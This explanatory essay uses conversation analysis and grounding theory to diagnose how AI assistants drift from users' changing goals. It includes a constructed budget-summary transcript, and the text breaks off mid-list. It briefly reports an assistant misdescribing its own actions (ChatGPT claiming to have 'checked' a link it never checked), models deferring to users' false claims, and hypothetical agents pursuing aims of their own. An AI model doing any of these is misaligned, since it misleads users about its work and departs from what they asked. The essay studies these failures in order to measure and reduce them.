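# Using conversation analysis to find and measure how AI assistants lose track of what users want

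## What it means for an assistant to lose track of a user's goal

An AI assistant loses track of a user's goal when, during a conversation, it starts working towards something other than what the user now wants. Its replies may still read well. Suppose a woman asks an assistant for a restaurant in Manhattan on Saturday evening and gets five suggestions. She mentions that she is vegan, and the assistant suggests five vegan places. She then says Brooklyn would be better because her father is coming and can't travel far from his flat there. The assistant calls Brooklyn a lovely choice and describes some of its neighbourhoods. When she asks it to book a table for three, it confirms one in Manhattan for Saturday, at the best reviewed vegan restaurant on its earlier list.

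The last reply satisfies the request just before it, since she asked for a table for three and got one. The fault appears only when you compare the booking with her earlier message about Brooklyn. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) uses a simpler version of the same case to distinguish three things a user may do as a conversation goes on. She may disclose a detail she had not mentioned (vegan), revise one she had (New York becomes Brooklyn), or move to a related task that keeps some of the old details (from finding a restaurant to booking it). The assistant therefore has to add information at some points and discard it at others, without being told when to do which.

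The woman's goal has three layers. Her latest instruction is to book a table for three. Her earlier requirements of Saturday, vegan food and Brooklyn still hold. Her underlying purpose is to have a dinner her father can get to. An assistant can carry out the latest instruction but break an earlier requirement, as this one did. It could also meet every stated requirement but fail to serve her purpose, for example by booking a vegan restaurant in Brooklyn that is an hour from her father's flat.

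Anthropic makes a similar division in *Claude's Constitution*, its account of how its assistant Claude should behave. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, the final goals behind them, and "background desiderata", the standards a user expects without stating them, such as keeping to the programming language already in use. These do not match the three layers exactly. The woman said "vegan" in a message that anyone with the transcript can point to, but no message contains an unstated standard, so the evidence that an assistant broke one is weaker. Askell and colleagues also limit what a user's purpose can justify. Someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them.

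The layers can also conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them. Within one rank, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, explicit instructions take priority over implicit ones, and then later ones over earlier ones. These rules settle the choice between Manhattan and Brooklyn, but not whether two instructions conflict in the first place, which is usually harder to decide. For example, "Book a table" comes after "I am vegan" but does not override it.

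### Active requirements, stale requirements and drift

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, have a simple notation for this. They treat a task as a finite set of requirements, G, and let the user edit the set in three ways:

- Add(g) turns G into G ∪ {g}.
- Delete(g) turns G into G ∖ {g}.
- Replace(g, g′) turns G into (G ∖ {g}) ∪ {g′}.

The woman starts with {restaurant, Saturday, Manhattan}. She adds "vegan", replaces "Manhattan" with "Brooklyn", and adds "book a table for three". The active requirements are everything the user currently wants from the task, after all additions, changes and withdrawals so far. "Manhattan" is now a stale requirement, one that the user has replaced or withdrawn but that still shapes the assistant's output.

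A stale requirement can also cause errors indirectly. Zhang and colleagues point out that an obsolete item may already have produced plans or conclusions, and that these can survive after the item itself is gone. This probably explains the restaurant case better. The assistant might well have named Brooklyn if asked for the location, but it booked from a shortlist it had drawn up for Manhattan.

Drift is a growing mismatch between the requirements the assistant acts on and those that are still active. Zhang and colleagues use "intent drift" more narrowly, for cases in which superseded parts of the user's intent still influence the answer. The broader definition also covers cases in which the assistant drops an active requirement, such as when it books a table in Brooklyn, as asked, but at a steakhouse. A mistake that the next message corrects is not drift, because the mismatch does not grow.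 The simulations in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* suggest how a mistake can develop into drift. Models often made assumptions in early turns, attempted a full solution too soon, and then relied on that attempt too heavily to recover.

The set notation suits tasks that divide into separate items, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, but the woman's purpose is not really an item. People also find out what they want partly by seeing what they get, so at some points in a conversation there may be no settled set for the assistant to match.

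### Four failures that resemble drift

A model may also give a bad result because it cannot do the task. To check, researchers can give the same model the complete final request in a single turn, which is called the clean condition in tests. Tack and colleagues found that GPT 5.5 solved 99.0% of a set of school mathematics problems stated whole, but 80.5% when the user reached the same problem through six changes. Inability can hardly explain that difference. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to a gap between what users express and what models understand, which larger models alone would not close. Ability still matters, though. When Tack and colleagues made database questions harder by withholding a hint, GPT 5.5 lost 3.6% of its accuracy on requests stated whole and 9.0% on the evolving versions, which suggests that models are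 less able to keep up with changes when the task is hard.

Forgetting is different from drift. A language model works from the text in its context window, which is the text it can take in at once. If software has cut or summarised away the message about Brooklyn, the model can no longer use it. Drift can happen even when every message is still in the context window. To test whether length was the cause, Zhang and colleagues built control conversations in which the user gave the final request at the start and then confirmed in each later turn that nothing had changed. The mean score was 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single complete request and 0.469 for conversations with the same number of turns but real revisions. Length therefore lowered the score, but far less than the revisions did. Better memory may not help much, since a summary can preserve both "Manhattan" and "Brooklyn" and still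 leave the model to work out which one applies.

Drift is also different from giving in to a user's false claim. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, had five models solve word problems and then asked, among other things, "Shouldn't it be 36?", a number chosen because it was never the right answer. A small Mistral model kept its correct answers only 63.1% of the time, while GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, kept more than 99% of them. The user in this experiment still wants the right answer but is wrong about the arithmetic, so the model should keep its answer. A user who says "Brooklyn, not Manhattan" can't be wrong in that way, because where she wants to eat is her decision, and the model should accept the correction at once.

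Ideally, a model would resist pressure but accept a user's legitimate changes of mind, though the same experiment gives some reason to doubt that these two abilities come together. GPT-4o also kept more than 70% of its wrong answers when Lachenmaier and colleagues questioned them. For the Mistral model, simply asking "Are you sure?" did about as much damage as the false suggestion, so some of what looks like deference to a claim may be a reaction to any sign of doubt. Training a model to resist pressure could also make it resist legitimate changes of mind, but this experiment used only mathematics problems and did not test that.

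Last, an agent might depart from the user's wishes because it has an aim of its own. Developers say they do not want this even when the aim is good. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, for example, describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. Such an agent would have reason to depart from a request even when the user stated it in full, and its departures should tend to serve its aim. A drifting assistant's errors mostly trace back to something in the conversation, such as a value the user abandoned or a guess the assistant made early on, and the restaurant case can be explained without assuming that the assistant had its own aim.

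Evaluations that give the model a complete request in a single message cannot show drift, however hard they are. The active requirements are the contents of that message, so the model has no outdated requirement to act on and no earlier instructions that could differ from the latest one. A model that never updates could score as well as one that updates perfectly. Tack and colleagues call the tracking of a changing request "invisible to static evaluation". Yet most evaluation has used single, complete requests, according to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, although real users often leave their instructions incomplete. The models tested in that paper did 39% worse on average when the request came in pieces.

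### Conversation analysis and next-turn evidence

A low score at the end of a conversation shows that the assistant lost track of the user's goal, but not where this happened or what either party could have done about it. People also have to notice and fix misunderstandings when they talk to each other, and conversation analysis, a branch of sociology, has studied how they do this for half a century.

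Conversation analysis is the close study of how people organise talk. Harvey Sacks developed it in the late 1960s and early 1970s with Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson. They recorded ordinary conversations on tape and transcribed them down to the pauses and overlaps. An analyst can replay the same few seconds of a recording many times, and recordings contain things that nobody would think to put in an invented example. *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) starts from facts that anyone can hear on such tapes: mostly one person talks at a time, and nobody fixes the length or order of turns beforehand, yet speakers change with little gap or overlap. The paper explains them with a short set of rules that the participants apply afresh at each point where a speaker could stop.

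The basic unit is the turn. In spoken conversation, listeners help shape each turn by starting to speak, holding back, or murmuring "mm hm" to keep the speaker going. In a typed exchange with an assistant, a turn is one message, and whoever writes it decides where it ends. The user therefore gets no sign of whether the assistant is following her until she has sent the whole message.

Many turns come in pairs, which analysts call adjacency pairs. A question calls for an answer, and a complaint calls for an apology or at least an excuse. People notice when such a response is missing. A sequence is a series of turns that carries out one course of action, and it can contain one pair inside another. If the assistant had responded to the woman's request for a table by asking "What time?", her "seven" would have answered that question, but the assistant would still have needed to respond to her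 request.

From this arrangement comes the idea that matters most for reading transcripts. A reply shows how its author took the turn before it. Someone who answers has treated the previous turn as a question, and as a question about some particular thing. Sacks and colleagues called this a "proof procedure" for the analyst, because it puts the parties' own understandings on the record and spares the analyst from guessing at them. The plainer term is next-turn evidence. Schegloff (1991), in *Conversation Analysis and Socially Shared Cognition*, has a good example. Someone asks which ones are closed and which are open, and the other person, pointing at a map, answers that most of them are, "this, this, this". It is a ready and helpful answer about shelters. The questioner had meant roads, discovers the misunderstanding from the answer, and says so. (The practices by which people put such troubles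 right go by the name of repair.)

Some next turns are stronger evidence of understanding than others. Schegloff notes that a speaker who says "oh" claims to have learned something, but the word need not reflect any event in the speaker's mind. In one of his examples, a woman's roommate reminds her that the roommate's boyfriend is coming. The woman says "Oh that's right", then adds that he is going to Berkeley, a detail she could have had only from the earlier telling. The added detail demonstrates that she remembers, which the "oh" only claimed. The assistant's "Brooklyn is a lovely choice" likewise only claims understanding. A fresh list of Brooklyn restaurants would have demonstrated it, but the user never got one. This distinction should probably carry more weight with assistants than with people, since a language model can produce an apt acknowledgement very easily.

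### How Clark's theory of grounding differs

The theory of grounding comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark and belongs to the psychology of language, though writers on AI often treat it and conversation analysis as one body of work. (Engineers also use "grounding" for the unrelated practice of linking a model's answers to documents.) Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, start from common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people hold mutually. They call the process of adding to it grounding. In this process, both people come to believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, and each knows that the other believes it too.

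The two traditions overlap. Clark and Brennan credit Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson's work on turns and repairs as the foundation of their model, and they count a fitting next turn as good evidence of understanding. But the traditions differ over what that turn is evidence of. Clark treats it as evidence of the speakers' beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. Schegloff, whose chapter follows Clark and Brennan's in the same book, takes up an objection from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who thought it untenable to picture shared knowledge as two computer memories with identical contents. People explain even simple sentences differently, and any attempt to reconcile their explanations itself needs reconciling. On this view, shared knowledge consists of procedures for displaying, checking and correcting how each person has understood the other.

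Koschmann and LeBaron (2003), in *Reconsidering common ground*, tried to apply Clark's theory to a recording of an abdominal operation and had difficulty. They concluded that common ground was "a confusing metaphor rather than a useful explanatory mechanism". A single operation is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and surgeons at work are very different from two people typing. But the objection has some force when one party is a language model, because it is far from clear what it would mean for the model to hold a belief about the user's beliefs, whereas anyone can read the booking in Manhattan. Clark's theory does supply a standard for how much understanding is enough, which varies with what the parties are trying to do. Test designers need such a standard, and a record of displayed understandings does not provide one by itself.

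## Reading a failed conversation turn by turn

Reading a failed conversation takes six steps. You choose the conversations, number their turns, name the action each turn performs, and read each reply as evidence of how its author understood the previous turn. Then you gather similar cases and study the ones that don't fit the pattern. *The Cambridge Handbook of Methods in Conversation Analysis*, by Robinson, Clift and colleagues, covers the field's methods in much the same order and leaves coding and counting until after the cases have been collected.

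### Choosing conversations and numbering the turns

The simplest way to get chat logs that nobody has judged for their interest beforehand is to draw a random sample. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist, wanted that kind of record when she filmed people using a photocopier for *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985). Analysts may be tempted to start with the worst failures instead. Healey, Hough and colleagues (2025) describe this temptation from their own work on repair in *Negotiating shared understanding*, for which they chose four examples from videos of German students designing a flat together. They concede that clear or controversial examples attract analysts and may not represent the rest. A random sample will also include conversations that seem to have gone well, and some of these may be failures, since a user who received a summary written for the wrong readers may have stopped typing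 without complaining.

Some questions do require a search. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) examines how users hold chatbots to account for errors. Erdal searched WildChat, a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations, for users reporting trouble and for runs of apologies from the chatbot, and ended up with 24 conversations. These are good evidence of how people complain, but they can't show how often chatbots fail or what happens when the user doesn't notice the error.

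The next step is to number the turns and keep their exact wording, because assistants often refer back to earlier turns and sometimes get them wrong. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes replies that present an altered version of the conversation as if both parties had already agreed to it, or that separate a contribution from the person who made it. Such errors are hard to catch because they look like accurate accounts of what was said earlier. With numbered turns, you can check an assistant's "as you asked" against what the user asked.

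### A constructed example

Here is a constructed conversation about a school district's budget report, which the user has attached. It shows how the procedure works and is not evidence of how often assistants fail like this. (Suchman avoided invented examples altogether.)

| Turn | Message | Action | How it takes the turn before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, user | "Can you summarise this budget report on one page for the school board?" | Requests a summary and sets its length and readers | Opens the conversation |
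| 2, assistant | "Happy to. I'd cover total spending, the main changes since last year and the decisions the board has to make. Does that work?" | Accepts and proposes an outline | As a request for something the board can act on |
| 3, user | "Yes. Add a table of spending by department." | Approves the outline and adds a requirement | As a proposal that is open to changes |
| 4, assistant | "Will do. I'll put it below the opening paragraph." | Agrees and gives the table a place | As an addition to the same page |
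| 5, user | "Actually, this is going to parents, not the board." | Replaces the readers | Lets the plan for the table stand and revises turn 1 |
| 6, assistant | "Good to know! I'll keep the language simple." | Acknowledges the change and promises plain wording | As a point about style |
| 7, user | "Let's skip the table. Also, what does 'fund balance' mean?" | Withdraws the table and asks a question | As good enough to move on from |
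| 8, assistant | "It's what a fund has left once you subtract what it owes from what it holds, a bit like savings." | Answers the question | As a question, with no sign of the withdrawal |
| 9, user | "Thanks. OK, back to the summary. Please write it." | Closes the question and returns to the task | As a sufficient answer |
| 10, assistant | "Here's your one-page summary for the school board, with the table you asked for." The page follows and ends with a glossary of six budget terms. | Delivers the document | As a go-ahead for the plan in turns 2 to 4 |

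The third column uses ordinary words because Clift and Mandelbaum (2024), in *Discovering a Candidate Phenomenon*, advise analysts to put off technical terms, which can lead them to decide too early what they are looking at. They recommend asking "Why that, now?" of each turn. "Why" refers to the action, "that" to the wording, and "now" to the position. In one of their examples, a radio interviewer asks the novelist Susan Shreve why she writes children's books. She mentions "entirely practical reasons", he suggests "Making money", and she repeats "Making money" instead of just saying "yes". Schegloff noticed the repetition and, after comparing similar cases, concluded that a speaker who repeats a suggestion like this also confirms having hinted at it earlier.

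Position matters in turn 5 too. "This is going to parents" would be information about the task at the start of a conversation, but here it comes after an agreed outline and with "actually" in front, so it replaces part of turn 1. The outline in turn 2 included "the decisions the board has to make", which parents don't need, so an assistant that had fully understood the change would probably have revised the outline. In turn 6, the assistant promises simple language but leaves the outline as it was.

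Turn 7 contains both a withdrawal and a question, but the assistant's reply in turn 8 addresses only the question. The assistant may have registered the withdrawal and seen no need to say so. The user can't tell, and in turn 9 she carries on as if the assistant had registered it.

By turn 10, the active requirements are a one-page summary of the report, written for parents, with no table. The assistant's reply fits on one page, but it addresses the board and includes a table, following requirements that no longer apply. Its phrase "the table you asked for" is true of turn 3 but ignores turn 7, which is easy to miss without turn numbers. The reply also adds a glossary, which she never requested. The assistant may have taken her single question about fund balance as a sign that readers would need definitions. Definitions might make sense for parents, but this page is addressed to the board.

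The user's turns need the same scrutiny as the assistant's. Hirst (1991), in *Does Conversation Analysis Have a Role in Computational Linguistics?*, recounts an experiment by Pirkko Raudaskoski with a telephone message service in which a person secretly played the machine. A caller wanted to leave a message for Eve. The system asked what she wanted to do, and she took this as an invitation to dictate the message. It asked again, and she rephrased the message. When it finally listed her options, she started on a message for Fred, apparently satisfied that Eve's was done, although the system had understood nothing. The system's turns look like reasonable requests for clarification when read alone, so an analyst needs the caller's replies to see the misunderstanding.

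### Gathering cases and studying the misfits

To judge whether the silence in turn 8 matters, you need other conversations in which a user changes a requirement and asks a question in the same message. Clift and Mandelbaum call such a starter set a seed collection, and they pass on a question from the analyst Gene Lerner: "What is this creature and where does it live?" Here the creature is an unacknowledged change, which appears in messages that also ask for something else. Common phenomena can produce very large collections, such as the 1,350 instances Schegloff had for one study of repairs that listeners prompted.

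The collection should also contain cases that turned out well. *From recordings to codes* (Stivers and Deppermann, 2025) says that conversation analysis consistently relies on contrasts between cases, and a collection of failures alone offers no contrast with success. Suppose that when a user puts a change and a question in the same message, the change is usually missing from the final document, but that in a few conversations the document is right even though the assistant never mentioned the change. Those few deserve the closest reading. Perhaps in each of them the assistant had not yet proposed a plan, in which case the failures may come less from the missing acknowledgement than from a plan that nobody revised. You then revise the description of the pattern until it covers these cases, or state where it stops applying. Reading this way identifies turns where the original error may have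 occurred (turns 2, 6 and 8 in the example), but estimating how likely each one is requires a different method.

Existing studies can suggest what to look for. Stevens, Korus-Du and Boden, in *The Art of Repair in Human-Agent Conversations*, examined 21 real chats from various kinds of work to see how users get a language model to put things right. Their approach was ethnomethodology, the study of the everyday methods by which people make sense of what others do, from which conversation analysis grew. They sort what they found as follows:

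- Six things can start a repair: errors, dissatisfactions, apologies, shortcomings, implicit signals and contextualization.
- The repair itself has three stages, with six ways to classify the trouble, three ways to specify it and seven ways to manage it.
- The process as a whole can be incremental, grounding or validating.

Stevens and colleagues conclude that users do repair work not only when the system fails but also to refine the style of an answer or reframe the request, and that a correct result comes out of this joint work. In turn 5, the user had changed her mind or learned something new, so what looks like a correction doesn't point to a mistake by the assistant. Counting every "actually" as an assistant error would therefore give a far too high error count. The taxonomy has 25 categories for 21 chats, so it is better used as a list of things that can happen than as a guide to how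 often they do.

*Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) provides a broader set of categories for naming users' actions. Its three-level hierarchy, built from 1,193 conversations between people and AI systems, includes requests for information, procedural guidance and content, as well as talk about the conversation itself.

### From a reading to a coding scheme

Coding means using written rules to give each turn, or pair of turns, a label from a fixed list. In *Finding codability*, Stivers and Rossi (2025) think coding is worthwhile only if the labels follow what the participants themselves treated as relevant. They discuss how to limit the phenomenon by its position and form, turn behaviour into variables, and identify social actions.

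For the budget conversation, you could limit the phenomenon to user turns that change a requirement and the replies to them. One variable records the type of change (addition, replacement or withdrawal). Another records whether the assistant demonstrates that it took in the change, only claims to have done so, or gives no sign. Turns 3 and 4 are then an addition with demonstrated uptake, because the assistant says where the table will go. Turns 7 and 8 are a withdrawal with no uptake. Coders may disagree about turn 6. One may think "I'll keep the language simple" demonstrates uptake, since simple language suits parents, while another considers it a polite acknowledgement. They need a rule, perhaps that the assistant must say where or how the document will change to demonstrate uptake, and that a general promise about style counts as a claim. This rule is somewhat arbitrary, but both coders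 can follow it.

Healey and colleagues describe a scheme of this kind for repair. Coders answer a series of yes/no questions about each turn, mostly about whether it edits, amends or repeats earlier talk. For some questions they have to look ahead, because what a turn was doing may depend on the response it gets. One of the German students says that something should preferably be square, the other says "the mirror", and the first replies, "No, the room." The coding depends on what the second student meant by "the mirror". If it was a request for clarification, the second student started the repair. If it was meant as agreement, the first student discovered a misunderstanding and corrected it herself.

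To test the rules, two people code the same conversations separately. The share of cases on which they agree can look better than it is, because drift may be rare and two coders who say "fine" nearly every time will agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 replies as failures and agree on 86 of the 100. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. The coders marked only three of the same replies as failures, which is poor agreement on what they were looking for. The next step is to go through the disagreements and rewrite the rules.

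Coders can also agree with each other and still be wrong. With the scheme that Healey and colleagues describe, about 75% of classifications match an expert's. But coding their four examples with it took less than an hour, including instruction, while selecting and analysing them took about twelve. The scheme ignores some rare kinds of repair and does not record what a repair was for.

The budget example would lose detail too. "Withdrawal, no uptake" describes turns 7 and 8, but it would also describe an assistant that ignored a message containing only the withdrawal, which is probably a different fault. The glossary doesn't fit the scheme because it doesn't correspond to any change the user made. It makes sense to store the turn numbers with the codes so that anyone who later counts the codes or turns them into a score can go back and read what happened.

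### Whether the method applies to machines

Some of what conversation analysts study in recorded speech is absent from typed chat. Typed messages have no intonation, and neither party can overlap the other. Hirst, reviewing early attempts to apply conversation analysis to computers, pointed out that the elaborate signals speakers use to show they have finished are absent too. A pause before an assistant's reply usually reflects computing time rather than the reluctance it might suggest in a person.

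In *Going up a blind alley*, Graham Button (1990) raised the deeper objection that computers cannot take part in conversation at all, because they have the wrong relation to its rules. Chapman (1992), in *Computer Rules, Conversational Rules*, states the argument most clearly. The rules in a program are explicit and cause the machine's behaviour, and the machine cannot break them. Conversational rules are mostly unstated and do not cause behaviour, and they still apply when people break them. If you decline to shake hands with someone you have just met, for example, they may think you rude and expect an explanation. Participants in a conversation are answerable for each turn in this way, and Button thought a computer could produce at best a "simulacrum" of conversation.

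Suchman had already shown that the method can work without settling this. The photocopier she studied had a help system that asked users about their copying job, assigned them a plan based on their answers, and displayed the next instruction whenever it detected the right action. She filmed first-time users, some in pairs so that they would explain themselves to each other. She divided her transcripts into four columns: what the users did that the machine couldn't detect, what it could detect, what it showed them, and the design rationale behind that.

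In one case, two users had finished making loose pages from a bound document and wanted two-sided copies of those pages. Their answers still described the original as bound, so the machine gave them instructions to copy a bound document again. They waited, tried opening and closing a cover, and finally went back and changed the answer. This closely resembles a stale requirement, although the users had never withdrawn it. The columns show that the users knew they had completed a step, but nothing the machine could detect indicated this. Suchman compared only the information available to each side, "without ascribing intent in any way" to the machine.

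The same comparison works for an assistant, with some differences. The model receives every word the user types, which is far more than the photocopier's sensors picked up, but those words don't include why the budget summary is now going to parents unless she says so. The fourth column is harder to fill because a designer could say why the photocopier displayed each instruction, while there is no equivalent way to look up why a language model produced a particular sentence.

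Suchman's work is also relevant to conversations without speech. She reviews a study in which instructors explained how to assemble a toy water pump face to face, by telephone, on tape or in writing. Whether they spoke or wrote mattered less than whether the two people could respond to each other. But another study of the same task found that instructors on the telephone asked explicitly whether the apprentice had found the right part more often than instructors who typed. So next-turn evidence should carry over to chat, but with fewer signs to read between messages.

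None of this makes the machine a conversationalist, and Suchman did not think it was one. In a 1986 talk, she called machines "resource-limited participants". She later published the talk as *Talk with Machines, Redux* (Suchman, 2021), with an afterword in which she wrote that her original argument still held. That was before language models became everyday assistants. They can now follow instructions that no system she had studied could have followed, so her estimate of what machines can do is more outdated than her method.

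Chapman answered Button more directly with the example of an Ethernet network, where only one machine should transmit at a time. No machine stores this rule, and collisions happen regularly, but the rule still defines them as collisions and the machines retransmit. So a computer can follow a rule of interaction that it neither stores nor always obeys. This reply looks stronger now than in 1992, because Button was criticising systems whose designers wrote conversational rules into them, whereas language models learn conversational patterns from text. Chapman admitted that the example leaves out social norms and thought these were the hard part, since a machine would have to account for its actions and help work out where trouble lay.

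Better performance may not satisfy Button's successors. Reeves (2022), in *Navigating Incommensurability Between Ethnomethodology, Conversation Analysis, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the ethnomethodological critique as a charge of category mistake that covers neural networks as well as older programs. If "understanding" is the wrong kind of word for what a machine does, no benchmark result will make it the right one. But diagnosing a failed conversation doesn't depend on that word. *Co-Disclosing the Computer* (2026) uses "conversation" for the organisation of the interaction and ascribes no mental states to the model. The budget example requires only this sense of the word, because an analyst can see that the page in turn 10 is addressed to the board without deciding whether the model understood turn 5.

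Button's objection does affect how to read an assistant's explanations. In one of Erdal's conversations, ChatGPT repeatedly gave a user the wrong link for laptop drivers, then suggested that the link might have changed since it "last checked", although it had never checked. Erdal calls this performative accountability, meaning that the user treats the chatbot as answerable and it produces the kind of reply an answerable person would give. Many current assistants can open a web page, so the same claim might now be true, but confirming it would require a record of what the assistant did. If the user asked after turn 10 why there was a table, the answer would show how the assistant understood her question, but it would be weak evidence of why the table was there.

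## Checking whether user and assistant have established shared understanding

In turn 7 of the budget conversation, the user says she wants to skip the table, and by turn 9 she carries on as if she and the assistant had settled the matter. Whether they had depends on what counts as shared understanding. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) gives the most detailed answer in Clark's tradition. It objects to theories in which a speaker adds something to common ground simply by saying it, because the listener may have misheard a word or thought of the wrong person, and the two would then go on with different ideas of what they had agreed.

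### Presentation and acceptance

Clark and Schaefer divide every contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other person gives evidence of having understood it, and the speaker treats that evidence as good enough. What was said becomes part of their common ground only after both phases are complete.

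One of their examples comes from recordings of everyday British conversations. A man asks how much Norman gets off. The other person says "pardon", so he repeats the question, gets the answer "oh, only Friday and Monday", and accepts it with a murmur. If the answer had been "about six hundred pounds a month", he would have discovered a misunderstanding. He can therefore tell that his question was understood only after he has heard the answer and found nothing wrong with it.

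The other party has to understand an acceptance too, so in theory each acceptance needs another, without end. Clark and Schaefer resolve this by proposing that people expect weaker evidence of understanding at each step. For example, one speaker gives a book number, the other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the other says thanks and moves on. Traum, who works on dialogue systems, suggests that a turn which only responds to an earlier one may need no acknowledgement. His simpler view is usually enough for reading chat logs, so you don't need to find a reply to every "OK".

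A presentation can also fail completely. In another of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, a speaker mentions a boy who used to be at Gordonstoun, a Scottish boarding school, and the listener asks his name. The speaker talks about other pupils instead, and the listener lets the question drop. Clark and Schaefer conclude that the listener contributed nothing, because moving on counts as acceptance only when the next turn is relevant to the last one.

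Turn 7 is similar but easier to miss, because the answer in turn 8 accepts half of the message. By this standard, the user and assistant never established that the table was gone, although the user had little reason to notice.

### Five kinds of evidence

Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence of understanding a listener can give, roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column of the table gives a hypothetical example of each as a response to turn 5, "Actually, this is going to parents, not the board."

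| Evidence | What the listener does | After turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | Keeps listening and shows no sign of a problem | Has no real equivalent in chat |
| Relevant next contribution | Takes a next step that fits | "Do any of the families need a translation?" |
| Acknowledgement | Says "uh huh", "yes" or the like | "Good to know!" |
| Demonstration | Shows what they took the speaker to mean | "Then I'll replace the board's decisions with what changes at each school." |
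| Verbatim display | Repeats the speaker's words | "To parents, not the board." |

This order suits telephone numbers better than chat, and for an assistant, demonstration probably belongs at the top. Clark and Schaefer also distinguish between noticing that someone has spoken, hearing the words correctly, and understanding what the speaker meant. Repeating the words mainly proves that the listener heard them. A language model receives the user's exact text, so hearing is rarely in doubt, and repeating "parents, not the board" would reveal little about whether the assistant was going to change the outline.

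The relevant next contribution may also deserve a higher rank. Clark and Schaefer put it second from the bottom, but Clark and Brennan call it "ordinarily an excellent piece of positive evidence". Someone who answers a question straight away shows how they understood it and passes up the chance to ask what it meant. This is stronger evidence when the response is more specific. For example, asking about translation makes sense if the readers are parents, while "Would you like it as a PDF?" would suit any readers.

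### How much evidence is enough

People can't confirm everything and don't try to. Clark's standard is that understanding only has to be good enough for current purposes. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time, because a single wrong digit would have made it useless. The two parties may also set different standards. A father teaching his five-year-old a game might keep checking long after the child thinks he has understood.

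In the budget conversation, the assistant needs to give very little evidence that it has understood where the table goes, since the user will see the table and can ask to move it. The intended readers affect almost every sentence on the page. Yet the assistant gives better evidence that it has understood the user about the table (turn 4) than about the readers (turn 6).

Giving evidence of understanding also takes work. According to the principle of least collaborative effort (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), people try to minimise their combined effort from the start of a contribution until both have accepted it. A rough description that the listener helps to complete may take less combined effort than a perfect one that takes the speaker a minute to compose.

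Clark and Brennan show that the medium changes how much effort each move takes. They compare media by eight features, such as whether people can see each other or reread earlier messages, and identify eleven kinds of effort. A nod takes almost no effort face to face, but when two people type to each other, even an "okay" is hard to time and may interrupt. Changing speakers is easy in conversation but laborious by letter, so letter writers try to do more in each turn. The user may be doing the same in turn 7, saving a message by combining a withdrawal with a question.

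Chat with an assistant has an imbalance of effort that was not an issue in these comparisons between people. An assistant can write a page of text or ask five questions in seconds, with almost no effort, but the user has to read the page or type five answers.

### Formulations

A listener can check their understanding of several turns at once with a formulation, a turn that states the gist or upshot of the talk so far and invites the other party to confirm or reject it. *Formulation* (Kurhila and Radice, 2023) cites Heritage and Watson's finding that a formulation deletes most of what the other person said, selects a part of it and transforms that part. In one example, a Slimmer of the Year winner tells an interviewer about a weekend alone and says "I almost jumped in the river". The interviewer replies that the winner had been prepared to commit suicide because of being "a big fatty". The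 winner had used neither phrase but agrees at once and continues the story.

Before writing the page in turn 10, the assistant could have stated the gist of the request by asking, "So that's one page for parents, in plain language, with no table?" The user could then have corrected any part of it in a few words. The assistant could also have stated an upshot, such as "Then I'll leave out the decisions the board has to make." The upshot is the better test of understanding because the user never said it, so the assistant would have had to infer it from her change.

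Turn 10 restates the request as "your one-page summary for the school board, with the table you asked for", but this comes with the finished page, so correcting a misunderstanding now means a rewrite. A "yes" to a formulation may also be unreliable. Kurhila and Radice note that people often respond to formulations as if agreement is expected, and a user in a hurry may approve a list that contains a mistake.

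### What to look for in a transcript

The first thing to look for is acknowledgements that have no content. "Good to know!" in turn 6 would fit after almost any message, so it can't show how the assistant understood the message it was answering. One way to test an acknowledgement is to imagine it in a different conversation. "I'll put it below the opening paragraph" in turn 4 would make no sense in most other conversations, and it also gives the user a restatement she can check.

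The next step is to look at the assistant's questions. In turn 2, it asks "Does that work?" about an outline, and the user responds by adding a table. A clarification, such as "Do the parents already know how school budgets work?", seeks a missing detail. A follow-up, such as "Would you like a shorter version for the newsletter?", takes the task further. Both kinds can show how the assistant understands the task so far, and a question about something the user has already settled is a sign of trouble.

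It is harder to find answers in which the assistant filled in a missing detail without saying so, because they contain no phrase for you to mark. It helps to list what would have to be true for the reply to be right, then look for the turn in which the user said so. In turn 10, the assistant wrote the glossary on the assumption that readers need six definitions, which the user never said. The assistant also guessed what the board needs in turn 2, but it put those guesses in the outline, where the user could have rejected them.

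### The Rifts study

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed three collections of English conversations to find out how often assistants do any of this. WildChat, the collection Erdal searched for complaints, supplied 55,344 conversations with OpenAI models, one from each user. Bing Chat, a Microsoft service that also ran on OpenAI models, supplied 13,100. MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant, supplied 490 dialogues for comparison.

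They coded what they call grounding acts, which fall into three groups:

- Advancing acts carry the conversation forward. They include any expected next turn, an acknowledgement, and a follow-up such as "Can you make it longer?"
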